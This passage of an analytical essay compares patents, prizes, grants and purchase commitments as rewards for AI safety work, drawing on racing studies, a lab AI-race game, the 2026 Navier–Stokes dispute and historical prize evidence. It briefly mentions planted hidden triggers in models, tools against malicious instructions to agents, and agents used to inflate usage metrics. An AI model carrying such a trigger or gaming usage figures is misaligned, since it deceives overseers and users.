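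A sponsor who pays runners-up may therefore have little effect on haste unless competitors know about the payments and trust them. The sponsor can publish the terms before work begins and report every payment to a runner-up. Some journals already promise not to penalise scooped papers. But Hill and Stein didn't test whether scientists slow down when they learn the true penalty, and some of their fear of being scooped may be justified. Scooped scientists received 20% fewer citations to their later work, and those early in their careers received 34% fewer. Teams that are scooped before submitting a paper also have little chance of getting into a top journal.

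### An AI race in the laboratory

Crystallographers rarely endanger anyone by hurrying, but Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied a race in which speed brought a risk of losing everything. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, they recruited people online and paired them as rival companies developing a technology. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid slightly more. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

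The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared them. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose all the points from the game. The chance of this rose with the player's share of Unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version of the game.

In a game of average length, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 points each. If both always chose Unsafe, each could expect about 61 points in the 10% version, 27 in the 60% version and 7 in the 90% version. So two Unsafe players would do worse than two Safe players only in the 60% and 90% versions.

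The main analysis covers 338 players. After the first round, they chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% version and 56% of the time in each of the others. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. They had also expected a player's attitude to risk, measured by a choice between six gambles, to predict Unsafe choices, but it did not.

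The odds of a player choosing Unsafe were more than twice as high if their opponent had just done so. This may be because some pairs were more reckless than others. In a regression that allowed for differences between pairs, the link was weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance.

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker still. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one behind seemed more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this was statistically significant in only one of the four main regressions that included the players' positions. In the two simpler regressions, which average over all situations, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, possibly because Unsafe choices had put them ahead.

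Researchers can use a game like this to test whether certain incentives are enough to make people take risks, but not to estimate how often a company would take them. A company answers to a board, has its reputation and far more than £2 at stake, and can have accidents that hurt outsiders, whereas a setback in the game hurt only the winner. All the players also had rivals, so nobody knows how often they would have chosen Unsafe when playing alone. The most useful follow-up for a sponsor would vary the loser's share of the prize.

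### The Navier–Stokes dispute

In September 2026, two of the leading AI developers were involved in a race in mathematics. One of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million reward, is a question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI began work on 1 September, after its researchers heard rumours that others had solved two of the prize problems. It used about 10,000 AI agents, at a cost of "millions of dollars", and a week later announced a proof that the equations can break down in a finite time.

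Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been doing closely related research with Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. Buckmaster publicly questioned whether OpenAI had raced to pursue an approach it learned about from their work, and whether their private material in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, had played a part. He also alleged that an OpenAI researcher, Sébastien Bubeck, had pushed to remove Alpöge as an author because Alpöge works for a competitor.

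OpenAI said it had not looked at either researcher's user data while pursuing the proof. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the two approaches appeared different, but acknowledged that rumours about Anthropic's models had prompted the effort. On the day it announced the proof, OpenAI said it was unlikely but possible that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

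Whichever account is right, OpenAI did not hurry for the money. It spent more than the prize was worth and, Mills reports, doesn't intend to claim it. It presented the proof as evidence of how fast its systems are improving. A sponsor who offers a prize for a famous goal may likewise start a contest for prestige, in which case the size of the prize would be a poor predictor of how hard companies will race.

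A computer has checked the proof, so the haste did not lead to a false result. But Howlett writes in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof seems to qualify for the prize only through a "controversial loophole". The proof relies on a smooth outside force acting on the fluid. OpenAI might have stopped there even without a rival, but a team in a hurry has good reason to settle for the easiest version of the problem that the rules allow.

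Other mathematicians objected to the race itself. *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof* (Voss, 2026) reports that 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed an open letter accusing AI companies of putting competitive speed ahead of checking results, giving credit and helping other researchers understand the work.

### How much carries over to frontier AI

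Competition lowers quality in Hill and Stein's model only if people agree on which projects are valuable, lose something by coming second, and do better work when they take longer. Frontier developers meet the first two conditions, since they build similar models for the same customers and can lose sales when they fall behind. The third depends on the kind of safety work. Testing a finished model takes time, so rushed tests are likely to be worse. A new idea for aligning AI may come suddenly, and a few more months would not necessarily improve it. Rewarding the first finisher may therefore do less damage when the reward is for an idea than when it is for a thoroughly tested system.

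The size of the effect in crystallography is a poor guide to its size in AI, because no equivalent score exists for the safety of a frontier model. Without one, developers might cut more corners than crystallographers do, since customers and sponsors can't easily tell which tests a developer skipped. A developer can often correct a faulty model much faster than biologists replaced a poor structure, but it can't recover stolen weights or undo a catastrophe.

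It is also unclear whether AI developers overestimate the penalty for coming second, as crystallographers do. Developers can see one another's releases and learn from their own sales how much a delay costs. But they can't see what their rivals have yet to release, and OpenAI spent millions of dollars based on a rumour.

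## Choosing between a patent, a prize, a grant and a purchase commitment

Economists who compare patents with prizes mostly have drugs and software in mind. They usually assume that an invention does more good the sooner it arrives, so they say little about haste. Their main conclusion, that the right reward depends on what the sponsor knows, is still useful for AI.

### What the sponsor knows

A sponsor who knew the cost and benefit of every potential invention would not need patents. Gallini and Scotchmer (2002), in *Intellectual Property*, point out that such a sponsor could choose the best projects and pay for them on delivery out of general taxes. A patent raises the money through a high price, which works like a tax on the buyers of a single product. Such a tax usually does more damage than a broad tax raising the same amount.

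The case for patents therefore depends on inventors knowing more than the sponsor about whether an invention will be useful. *The Economics of Invention Incentives* (Wright, 1983) gave the first formal analysis of this. Inventors often do know more than a government, and a patent encourages them to act on what they know, because they lose their own money if they are wrong. If the sponsor knows enough about the invention's value, a prize or a research contract can do the same job without letting the inventor charge a high price.

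The choice also depends on who can bear the risk of failure. Brennan, Macauley and Whitefoot (2011), in *Prizes or Patents for Technology Procurement*, argue that a prize works best when the sponsor can describe what it needs but not the technology that would provide it, and when inventors would not start without a guaranteed payment. A patent works better when the sponsor can't describe the need and inventors can bear the risk themselves.

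With a grant, the sponsor can't easily see how hard a researcher is working. Rietzke (2015) explains in *Push or Pull?* that a prize gives researchers a strong reason to work hard even when nobody can observe their effort. Gallini and Scotchmer think repeated funding reduces this problem with grants, because researchers who want another grant need to show results from the last one.

### A worked example

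Suppose a company can develop a program that blocks malicious instructions before they reach an AI agent, and that extra copies cost nothing. At $10 nobody buys it, and each $1 price cut adds a million users. Demand is then P = 10 − Q, where P is the price in dollars and Q is the number of users in millions.

With a patent, the company earns the most by charging $5. Five million people buy the program, which gives the company a profit of $25 million and the buyers $12.5 million of value beyond what they pay. Another five million people would get an average benefit of $2.50 each from the program but don't buy it at that price. The $12.5 million of benefit they miss is the deadweight loss.

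If a sponsor instead pays the company a $25 million prize and makes the program free, the company earns the same and all ten million people use it. The total benefit rises from $37.5 million to $50 million.

The prize money is not itself a loss to society, because it only changes hands, but raising it can be costly. Taxes discourage some people from working, for example. If each dollar of tax does 30 cents of damage, the prize costs society $7.5 million, which is still less than the patent's deadweight loss. At 50 cents, the two losses are equal. Most economists who write about prizes believe monopoly prices do more damage than taxes, but Spulber (2014), in *Prices versus Prizes*, rejects the argument from deadweight loss altogether, partly because market prices help guide inventors. A charity that funds a prize doesn't have to collect taxes, but it gives up whatever else it could have done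 with the money.

Misjudging the value can cause an even larger loss. Suppose the research costs $20 million. With a patent, the company develops the program, and society gains $17.5 million after research costs. If a sponsor replaces the patent with a prize of only $15 million, nobody develops the program and society gains nothing.

The sponsor can also be too optimistic. If demand is really P = 4 − Q, the program is worth $8 million even when everyone can use it free. A patent would earn the company $4 million, so no company would spend $20 million to develop the program for a patent alone. A $25 million prize would still get it developed, at a net loss to society of $12 million.

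Now suppose the company knows whether demand is high or low, but the sponsor doesn't. If p is the probability of high demand, the prize gives society an expected gain of 30p − 12(1 − p), in millions of dollars, and the patent gives 17.5p. The prize is better if p is above 49%. If raising the money also does 30 cents of damage per dollar, p has to be above 80%. A sponsor who is unsure about demand and has to tax people to pay for a prize should be reluctant to replace a patent with one.

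### Letting inventors choose

A sponsor can also offer a reward alongside patents. *Rewards versus Intellectual Property Rights* (Shavell and van Ypersele, 2001) describes a system where the inventor may keep the patent or give it up for a payment, in which case anyone can use the invention.

Offering to buy patents can help even when the government doesn't know how valuable each program is. Suppose two companies have each spent $3 million on a program, one with the high demand in the example and one with the low demand. The government offers each company slightly more than $4 million for its patent. The company with low demand accepts, because its patent would earn only $4 million. Its program becomes free, which removes a deadweight loss of $2 million. The other company keeps its patent, so nothing changes for its customers.

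Shavell and van Ypersele conclude that this optional reward is always better than patents alone. Their model assumes that raising the money does no economic damage, but they accept that taxes do some, which weakens the case. In the example, the gain disappears once each dollar of tax does about 50 cents of damage.

A government could pay inventors according to sales. It would then set the reward using what it learned after the product was on the market, which may be as much as the inventor knew before starting. But an inventor can inflate sales. If the reward for each pill of a new drug exceeds the cost of making it, the company gains by buying its own pills. This is easier with software, since a company could have its own AI agents use the product to raise the usage figures.

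### Kremer's patent buyout

Kremer (1998), in *Patent Buyouts*, proposes an auction to find out what a patent is worth:

1. The inventor asks for an auction, and companies submit sealed bids for the patent.
2. The government estimates the patent's market value from the bids, multiplies it by a fixed markup, and offers the inventor that amount.
3. The inventor accepts the offer or keeps the patent.
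4. If the inventor accepts, the government usually lets everyone use the invention. It sells a few patents, chosen at random, to the highest bidder.

Without the random sales, bidders would have no reason to bid honestly. The markup is there because inventors capture only part of the value they create. Kremer estimates that original research is worth up to 3.33 times as much to society as to the company that pays for it, and suggests paying at least twice the bid. In the worked example, companies would bid $25 million for the high-demand program, and doubling that gives $50 million, which is what the program is worth when it is free.

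The markup also makes inventors more willing to sell. Suppose bidders know only that a patent is worth between $10 million and $40 million, with every value equally likely, while the inventor knows the exact figure. Without a markup, bidders worry that the inventor will sell only if they have bid too much, so they offer $10 million and the inventor refuses. With a markup of two, they bid $25 million, the government offers $50 million, and the inventor accepts no matter what the patent is worth.

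Kremer thinks collusion may be the main weakness. Most bidders never have to buy anything, so an inventor can bribe them to bid high. If the government bases its offer on the third-highest bid, the inventor has to bribe at least three of them.

Kremer recommends starting with drugs, because bidders can learn a lot from drug trials and other firms can easily make most drugs once the patent is gone. Frontier AI has neither advantage. Developers rely mainly on secrets, and a rival can't value a secret training method without seeing it, after which the rival has little reason to pay for it.

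### Roin's objection

Roin (2014), in *Intellectual Property versus Prizes*, argues that the usual comparison of patents with prizes misunderstands patents. A patent gives its owner a right to keep competitors out, but it doesn't guarantee a monopoly price or profit. A government can leave the patent in place and still subsidize the product or limit its price.

Many rich countries already do this with medicines. The patient pays a small charge, and the national insurer pays the drug company a price it negotiated. The government therefore largely decides the reward, much as it would with a prize. In the worked example, the government could pay the software company $25 million to give its program away, and the company could keep its patent.

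Roin sees an advantage in letting an inventor keep the patent. The inventor can then refuse a bad offer and negotiate again when people learn more about what the invention is worth, while one who has given up the patent has to trust the government. Kremer describes how Eli Whitney sold South Carolina the rights to the cotton gin for $50,000 in 1802. The next year the state stopped paying, sued to get its money back and had Whitney arrested, although the legislature reversed course in 1804.

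William Fisher and Talha Syed, two legal scholars quoted by Roin, defend prizes. They accept that subsidies and price discrimination reduce the deadweight loss from patents, but say that only competition between manufacturers can remove it. Subsidies also don't solve the problem that Wright identified, because a government that doesn't know what an invention is worth can set a subsidy too high or too low just as easily as a prize.

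Roin's argument is more convincing for AI. Competition lowers prices only if other companies can make the product, and a developer that gives up its patents still has its model weights, data and trade secrets. Roin notes that even Kremer, writing later with Rachel Glennerster, preferred purchase commitments to buyouts for some vaccines, because few firms might be able to make those vaccines. A sponsor who wants an AI safety tool to be cheap should therefore write the price and the right to use it into the contract. Prize sponsors often ask for less. Of 21 prizes whose terms Brennan and colleagues list, only four required winners to hand over their intellectual property, and 14 required only a licence.

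### A prize can cause the same race as a patent

Replacing a patent with a prize for the first success doesn't by itself slow anyone down, since both reward whoever finishes first. Brennan and colleagues observe that virtually all economic models of patents treat winning a patent as winning a prize. In the two-firm race described earlier, a firm gained $45.5 million by working faster towards a $1 billion reward, and it would gain the same amount whether customers or a sponsor paid the billion.

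Shavell and van Ypersele discuss racing only briefly. They argue that it affects patents and rewards alike, and so gives no reason to prefer either. That is correct for those two options, but both reward finishing first, and a sponsor worried about haste can choose an option that doesn't.

Some of the proposed improvements on patents would make a race worse. Kremer's markup at least doubles the winner's reward. If the reward in the two-firm race were $2 billion, a firm would gain $91 million by working faster. Kremer wants a larger reward because patents pay too little for original research, and he expects buyouts to discourage companies from developing near-copies to take a share of someone else's profits. Both are good reasons to use buyouts for a new drug. Gallini and Scotchmer count faster progress as one of the two main justifications for intellectual property, but the sponsor of a reward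 for a frontier model may be trying to avoid it.

Grants put less pressure on a team to finish first, though the team may still hurry to impress the sponsor before the next round of funding. Gallini and Scotchmer warn that a company with a fixed-price contract may work too slowly. Slow work is a drawback when developing a vaccine, but could be an advantage in research that needs a frontier model.

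A purchase commitment can also cause a race if the sponsor promises all its purchases to the first supplier.

### Harm to people who don't buy the product

Patents reward useful inventions because people pay more for things they find useful. Roin points out that what consumers pay measures an invention's worth to society only if they receive all its benefits and bear all its costs. AI often affects other people as well.

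Suppose the high-demand product in the worked example is an AI model instead of a safety program, and each user causes $5 of harm to strangers, for instance through fraud. With a patent, the developer still earns $25 million from five million users. The model benefits its users and developer by $37.5 million and harms strangers by $25 million, so its net benefit before development costs is $12.5 million. If it cost $20 million to develop, society is $7.5 million worse off, even though the developer makes a $5 million profit.

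A prize that made the model free would do more damage than a patent, because ten million people would use it and the $50 million of harm would cancel the whole benefit. The high price under a patent, which causes a deadweight loss for a harmless product, limits the harm from a dangerous one. Bids in Kremer's auction would not reflect the harm, because bidders care about profit. They would still bid $25 million, and the government would pay $50 million to give the model away.

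Safety tools have the opposite problem, because a patent pays too little for them. Suppose each user of the original program also protects strangers from $5 of harm. The program is then worth $100 million if everyone can use it free, but a patent on it still earns only $25 million. If the research cost $30 million, no company would do it for the patent, although society would gain $70 million. A sponsor has to estimate the value of protecting strangers itself, because that protection has no market price.

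### Matching the reward to the goal

Maurer and Scotchmer conclude that the best reward for research depends on the circumstances. Four circumstances matter most for AI.

If the sponsor can't say what would count as success, it can't write fair rules for a prize or a purchase commitment, and a grant is usually better. If it can state the goal but can't reliably test whether anyone has reached it, a large prize encourages people to pass the test without solving the problem. Even with a reliable test, the sponsor can pay too early. Gallini and Scotchmer raise this concern about vaccine prizes, because a better vaccine may arrive after the money has been spent.

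If customers will pay for the product, the sponsor may only need to pay for the benefits to people who don't buy it. If speed could do harm, the sponsor should avoid paying only the first developer to finish, even if the goal is easy to specify and verify.

A sponsor can also combine rewards. Che, Iossa and Rey, in *Prizes versus Contracts as Incentives for Innovation*, find that the best way to buy an innovation is to combine a cash prize with a contract to carry out the project. The sponsor favours the innovator in the competition for the contract only if the idea is valuable enough. For a safety tool, the sponsor could pay several teams for prototypes and let them all compete to supply the finished version.

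The table applies the four questions to some possible goals. The answers about speed assume that the people most likely to attempt each goal are the ones working on it, such as outside researchers for the hidden trigger and frontier developers for the safety tests.

| Goal | Can the sponsor specify it? | Can it verify success? | Is there a paying market? | Would speed do harm? | Suitable reward |
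|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a hidden trigger that the sponsor planted in a model | Yes | Yes | No | Little | Prize, with payments for partial results |
| Build a device that lets a data centre run AI models but not train them | Mostly | Yes, if experts try to defeat it | Not yet | Little | Purchase commitment open to several suppliers |
| Protect AI agents from malicious instructions | Partly | Partly | Yes | Little | Ordinary sales, with a subsidy for benefits to strangers |
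| Find new ways to understand what happens inside AI models | No | Only afterwards | Small | Little | Grants |
| Solve the alignment problem | Not yet | No | Some | Yes, if it takes newer models | Grants, and small prizes for partial results |
| Test a frontier model thoroughly before release | Yes, as a list of tests | Yes, with an independent auditor | Small | Yes | Equal payment to every developer that passes, with no bonus for being first |
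| Build a more capable frontier model | Yes | Yes | Very large | Yes | None |

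## What the historical evidence says about prizes and patents

Sponsors eventually pay out most modern prizes. Williams notes that winners had claimed all but a handful of the roughly 200 prizes on a list from 2009. That doesn't show that the prizes worked, because the winners might have succeeded without them. The Archon X Prize for Genomics, for example, offered $10 million for a method of reading 100 human genomes in ten days for less than $10,000 each. Several companies were investing in faster sequencing before the prize existed, so a win would not have shown that the prize helped.

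To measure the effect of a prize, researchers have to estimate what inventors would have done without it. Few studies do this convincingly, and no single study is enough to answer every question a sponsor might ask. A prize that makes inventors work harder could still be worse than a patent, and even one that is better than a patent could make them race.

### Prizes for farm machinery

The best evidence that promised prizes lead to more invention comes from Victorian agriculture. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) studies the competitions at the Royal Agricultural Society of England's annual shows between 1839 and 1939. A year before each show, the Society announced which kinds of machine it wanted and what it would award. Its engineers then tested the entries, for instance by driving reaping machines through a local farmer's crop. Inventors entered 15,032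 machines and tools and won 1,986 awards. They could also patent the inventions they entered.

Brunt and colleagues sorted the entries and British patents by type of machine, then checked whether the numbers in a category rose when the Society offered more awards for it. This comparison can mislead, because a sponsor may offer prizes where inventors are already making progress. Between 1856 and 1872, however, the Society rotated its categories, testing machines for tilling and draining one year, for growing and harvesting crops the next, and for preparing crops and animal feed the year after that. It had fixed this order in 1855, so later bursts of invention could not have influenced it.

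The table shows how much each kind of offer raised the numbers in its category, before adjusting for money and medals that the Society offered together. A renewed patent is one whose owner paid a £50 fee to keep it in force after the third year, which suggests the invention was worth something.

| Offer | Entries, 1839–1939 | Entries, 1856–72 | Patents, 1856–72 | Renewed patents, 1856–72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
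| Twice as much prize money | 7% | 12% | Under 1% | No clear effect |
| One more medal of any kind | 12% | No clear effect | 8% | 18% |
| One more gold medal | 53% | 144% | 16% | 23% |

The effect on entries is easier to believe than the effect on patents. Neither money nor medals had a statistically significant effect on patenting over the whole century or from 1853 to 1880. The effect appears only in the rotation years, which Brunt and colleagues trust most. They point out that rotation also gave inventors longer notice. But the evidence from those years is limited, because the patent analysis covers only ten categories and the Society announced just 16 gold medals in all the years studied. The rotation decided when each group of machines had its turn, but the Society could still choose which of them deserved a gold medal. After an adjustment for prize money, a gold medal raised patents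 by 12%, and the effects on renewed patents were no longer statistically significant.

Inventors don't seem to have entered for the cash. On average, a prize was worth about a third of the price of one machine of the winning model. Doubling the number of cash prizes raised entries by 23%, but increasing their average value did not. Winners could advertise the Society's approval to farmers, which was probably worth more to them than the money. Since all the prizes were small compared with the cost of developing a machine, the study can't show what a very large prize would have done.

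A prize could also raise patenting in one category by drawing inventors away from another. Brunt and colleagues followed people who entered or patented repeatedly, and found no significant tendency to switch to the categories with prizes. They also found that gold medals raised patenting among people who never entered the competitions. Their explanation is that all inventors learned from the Society's announcements which machines farmers needed. But the result could also mean that something other than the competitions raised patenting.

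Patent counts also have weaknesses. Inventors may have patented more designs because rivals could copy them once they were shown in public. Some may have held back a finished machine until its category was eligible for a prize. Either would raise the count without any additional invention. But inventors patented fewer than one in five of the machines they entered, so the count excludes most of what the prizes might have encouraged.

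### Medals for finished work

At the Great Exhibition of 1851, in London's Crystal Palace, juries gave awards to outstanding exhibits that already existed. In *Prizes, Publicity and Patents*, Moser and Nicholas (2013) used American patent records and found that patenting in the prize-winning technologies rose by 40% after 1851 compared with other exhibits. The result held when they controlled for earlier trends in each technology and for the quality of the patents.

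The juries may still have been good at identifying promising technologies, in which case patenting would have risen without the awards. Moser and Nicholas also looked at technologies that appeared on the front page of *Scientific American*, and suggest that publicity may be an important reason why awards encourage later invention. If so, a sponsor might get much of the same effect from good magazine coverage.

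Tom Nicholas found something similar in Japan, where competitions had awarded 1.2 million prizes by 1911, most of them without money. According to Williams, the prizes raised patenting by about 30%. But *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation?*, a 2022 review by Kudymowa, Tsai and Hird for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, adds that the effect appeared only in less technologically developed regions and that the estimates were imprecise.

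The same review describes a much larger study of modern science, in which Jin, Ma and Uzzi matched topics whose researchers had won one of 405 scientific prizes with similar topics that had no winner. In the five to ten years after a prize, the winning topics had 40% more publications and attracted 37% more newcomers. Neither figure measures invention, and the newcomers presumably left other topics. But a sponsor who gives an award for an achievement in AI should expect the award to attract people who never competed for it.

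### Inventors who preferred patents

Supporters of prizes often cite the Royal Society of Arts, founded in London in 1754. In *Prestige and Profit*, Khan (2017) examined its records and concluded that its prizes did little for British industry. Unlike the Agricultural Society, the Royal Society of Arts made winners give up any claim to a patent.

Between 1754 and 1782 the Society of Arts offered about £150,000 in cash and medals and paid out £28,000. More than half of this went to painting, drawing and other "polite arts". Manufacturing and mechanics together received 16%. In a random sample of about 2,500 awards made up to 1850, only 14.8% were for things of a patentable kind.

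Khan's explanation is that inventors with valuable inventions chose patents and left the prizes to others. Suppose the Society offers £50 for a better gas meter. An inventor whose meter would earn £5,000 under a patent ignores the offer, while one whose small improvement would earn £10 applies for it. The Society then pays for the lesser invention. In 1815, Samuel Clegg patented a highly profitable gas meter, and the Society gave its gold medal to someone else for an incremental improvement on it. John Morris, a carpenter, turned down 20 guineas for improved window shutters because he preferred a patent. Even Bryan Donkin, a vice-president of the Society, accepted its medals for two minor machines but patented his major inventions.

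Khan also counted the patents taken out by 1890 in the field of each award. The fields in which the Society gave gold and silver medals had fewer patents than the fields of its other awards. Khan reads this as further evidence of sorting, but accepts that there could be other reasons. Medals may have gone to fields such as agriculture, where patents mattered less. The study also does not estimate how much people would have invented without the Society's awards.

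The historical evidence is therefore strong only against small prizes that require inventors to give up something more valuable. An AI developer asked to publish its best training method in return for a modest prize would face a similar choice, and would probably keep the method secret. But most modern sponsors let winners keep their patents, so inventors don't have to choose.

Sorting can be useful. The optional reward that Shavell and van Ypersele proposed relies on it to make less profitable inventions free for anyone to use. That helps only if the inventions are useful, and the Society was a poor judge of usefulness. In 1795 it was still offering premiums for spinning wheels, decades after spinning was mechanised. It also paid for a method of making a dye called Turkey red, found that the method didn't work, offered the premium again, and in 1764 paid for another method that failed to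 achieve what it wanted.

### Medals at the Massachusetts fairs

*Inventing in the Shadow of the Patent System* (Khan, 2014) examines whether judges gave awards to the most inventive work. It covers 5,158 exhibits from twelve industrial fairs in Massachusetts between 1837 and 1874. Khan traced the exhibitors in patent and census records and compared them with American patentees in general.

Almost nothing about an exhibit predicted whether it would win a gold or silver medal. In the sample, 37% of heating and power equipment won gold or silver, as did 35% of clothing, even though nearly all of the equipment was patentable and most of the clothing was not. Inventions whose patents had been sold, a rough sign of commercial value, were no more likely to win medals. Wealthier exhibitors, however, were slightly more likely to win. Exhibitors were also richer than patentees, owning about twice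 as much real estate in 1860.

Individual decisions look just as arbitrary. Isaac Lamb's knitting machine won silver at the Paris World's Fair of 1867 but only bronze in Massachusetts two years later. Judges found "no distinctive feature" in one steam engine and still gave it a diploma. In 1874 the managers complained that each panel of judges set its own standard. Medals give inventors little reason to improve their work if doing so hardly raises their chance of winning.

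Every exhibit in the sample had won at least a diploma, so the study compares higher awards with lower ones and doesn't show whether judges were good at rejecting bad work. The fairs also had to attract paying visitors, and their medals rewarded workmanship as well as novelty. Khan argues that patents were more consistent, because trained examiners applied the same rules across the country. But an examiner decides only whether an invention is new, which is easier than deciding which of two inventions is better. Khan calls it difficult, if not impossible, to determine whether the medals led anyone to invent more.

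The main lesson of the Massachusetts fairs for a modern sponsor is that judging can go wrong. The Agricultural Society avoided some of these judging problems by measuring performance, for example by using an instrument to record how much force each plough needed. Its judges could also withhold prizes. In 1877 they withheld a gold medal for a sheaf-binding machine because none of the entries worked well enough. An improved machine by the American manufacturer Cyrus McCormick won it the following year.

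### Longitude and other famous stories

Arguments for prizes often begin with a few well-known cases. Khan (2015), in *Inventing Prizes*, calls several of them potentially misleading, including the longitude prize, the French government's purchase of Daguerre's photographic process, and prizes for substitutes for butter and for ivory billiard balls. A single success can't show what would have happened without the prize, and people rarely retell the failures. The Society of Arts made no award for two thirds of the premiums it offered before 1783.

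The longitude prize is a less encouraging example once its payment history is included. Parliament offered up to £20,000 in 1714, and the clockmaker John Harrison solved the problem in the 1750s after decades of work. According to Brunt and colleagues, a bitter dispute over the conditions delayed partial payment until 1773. Khan writes that the prize was never paid out. At a 5% discount rate, an inventor who expected a 15-year wait and a 50% chance of payment would have valued the £20,000 at only about £4,800.

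Burton and Nicholas tested the prize against wider data in a 2015 study. According to Khan's summary, they found little relationship between payments to inventors and progress in the industry, measured by new firms and patents. They also found that better inventions were more likely to be patented. This weakens the claim that the prize money created an industry, but it doesn't show that the offer was useless. The offer may have attracted inventors who were never paid, and the study's measures would leave out any improvement a craftsman made to a clock without patenting it or starting a firm.

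### Modern grand prizes

The Ansari XPRIZE of 2004 did much to revive interest in large prizes. According to Brunt and colleagues, 26 teams together spent more than $100 million pursuing its $10 million. The aerospace designer Burt Rutan led the winning team, and Paul Allen funded it. Williams classes their flights as a demonstration, since the rules did not require a craft that anyone could sell. Nobody has a good estimate of when private spaceflight would have arrived without the prize.

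Researchers have studied the driverless-vehicle challenges run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, more rigorously. Sigurdson used data on more than 1,600 people to compare scientists who took part in the 2005 contest with similar scientists who did not. Kudymowa and colleagues report that over the next ten years, participants had 31% more co-authors per year than the comparison group and worked more often with people from other disciplines. Scientists who were already starting to work with more people may have been keener to enter, and matching on past records can't fully rule that out. The study also doesn't show whether the contest led to better vehicles or led to them sooner.

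The Google Lunar XPRIZE offered $30 million to private teams for missions to the Moon, but nobody won in the roughly ten years it ran. In an interview that Kudymowa and colleagues quote, Khan complains that Google received a decade of publicity and paid nothing for it. The teams bore the costs. Kay, who studied the contest during its run, found that visibility, prestige and the hope of later sales attracted entrants more than the cash did. The teams may therefore have gained something without winning, though no one has measured how much.

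It is hard to tell why a prize went unclaimed. In 1994 the Rockefeller Foundation offered a $1 million prize for a test for gonorrhoea and chlamydia that was 99% accurate and cost less than 25 cents. Nobody claimed the prize. The sum may have been too small, or the conditions too strict. A prize can also go unclaimed because the goal was impossible at the time.

These contests are the closest precedents for a large AI prize, but the evidence on them is the weakest. A 2012 study of such contests by Murray and colleagues, which the Rethink Priorities review draws on, found no common framework for evaluating them. Sigurdson looked for rigorous quantitative studies of large modern prizes and found none that examined effects beyond the immediate technical solution. In 2026, Challenge Works' *10 Must-Reads on Prizes* still described robust evidence as lacking. That admission is more credible because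 Challenge Works has run more than 100 prizes and would benefit from saying otherwise.

### Why spending by competitors is a poor measure

Supporters of prizes often point to how much competitors spend. Kudymowa and colleagues collected figures showing spending of 2 to 50 times the purse, and guess that the average large prize attracts spending of 2 to 10 times its value. They did not check the figures, and suspect that people study successful prizes more often than failures. Their sources' figures for the Ansari XPRIZE include both 10 and 40 times the purse. They also report that development cost three times the prize in the Agricultural Society's case, but the 2011 version of the study they cite compares the prizes with the selling price of a single machine.

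Even an accurate ratio of competitors' spending to prize money would not measure a prize's benefit, because that spending is a cost. Suppose ten teams each spend $10 million trying to win a $10 million prize for a solution worth $200 million to society. Together they spend $100 million, ten times the prize. If one of them succeeds, the net benefit to society is $100 million, since the prize itself is only a transfer.

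If the teams try unrelated approaches, each with a 20% chance of success, the probability that at least one works is 89%. The expected benefit is $179 million, which is $79 million more than the teams spent. But if all ten try the same approach, they succeed or fail together, so the probability of success is only 20%. The expected benefit is then $40 million, which is $60 million less than they spent. In both cases, the teams spent ten times the purse.

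A higher ratio can also mean a worse result. With unrelated approaches, seven teams would produce an expected net benefit of $88 million, and the last three would cost more than they add. If each of the ten teams spent another $5 million just to finish before the others, the ratio would rise to fifteen to one without making a solution any more likely. Loury's model of patent races predicts this waste, yet Challenge Works counts such spending as "financial leverage" and lists it among the central effects of prizes.

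Some of the spending attributed to a prize would have happened anyway. A simple ratio of spending to prize money would credit the Navier–Stokes prize with everything OpenAI spent on the problem, although OpenAI wasn't working for the money. Similarly, if a sponsor offered a frontier developer $1 billion for a goal that needs a new model, and the developer spent $10 billion on computing, the sponsor could report great success even though the prize might only have led the developer to build its next model sooner.

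To judge a prize, a sponsor would need to know what the teams would otherwise have done with the money, how different their approaches were, and what the results were worth, but published ratios don't include this information.

### Effort, patents and racing

The evidence that prizes increase effort is fairly good. It includes the farm-machinery study and a randomised experiment, described by Williams, in which Boudreau and Lakhani gave more than 500 programmers ten days to solve a problem for NASA. Some groups competed for $1,000 and others for no money. The cash nearly doubled performance and had more effect on the most skilled. This may not conflict with the finding that Victorian inventors cared more about medals, since a programmer with ten days and no product to sell has little use for advertising. Neither study shows how a company would respond over several years.

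Kudymowa and colleagues summarise a study of about 10,000 software contests. Limiting the number of entrants made each work harder, as Loury's model would predict, but reduced the chance of an exceptionally good solution. Larger contests did better overall on problems where nobody knew which approach would work.

None of these studies compares similar inventions under prizes and under patents, so they don't show which system is better. Inventors could have both a patent and a prize from the Agricultural Society. The Society of Arts made them choose, and the best inventors chose patents, which shows only that patents paid more than that society's prizes. A sponsor today usually adds a prize to whatever protection inventors already have, and evidence from the rotation years suggests that this can produce some extra invention. Even that evidence is indirect for frontier AI, where patents matter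 little.

Hardly any evidence shows whether prizes cause less racing than patents. Most of the prizes researchers have studied did not go to the first finisher. The Agricultural Society rewarded the best machine at a show whose date everyone knew, so an inventor gained nothing from the Society by finishing a month early. The Crystal Palace juries also judged finished work. The Ansari XPRIZE did go to the first team to succeed, but the available studies cover what teams spent and why they entered, not whether they skipped tests to win.

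In 1855 a group of manufacturers objected that the Agricultural Society's prizes were "an undue stimulus to competition". They were established firms who disliked newcomers, so they may have been more concerned about lost sales than careless work. Challenge Works, a contest organiser, advises that contests for the first to reach a target favour speed, while those for the best result by a deadline favour quality and novelty. This is plausible and fits the race models, but it is advice rather than a measured result.

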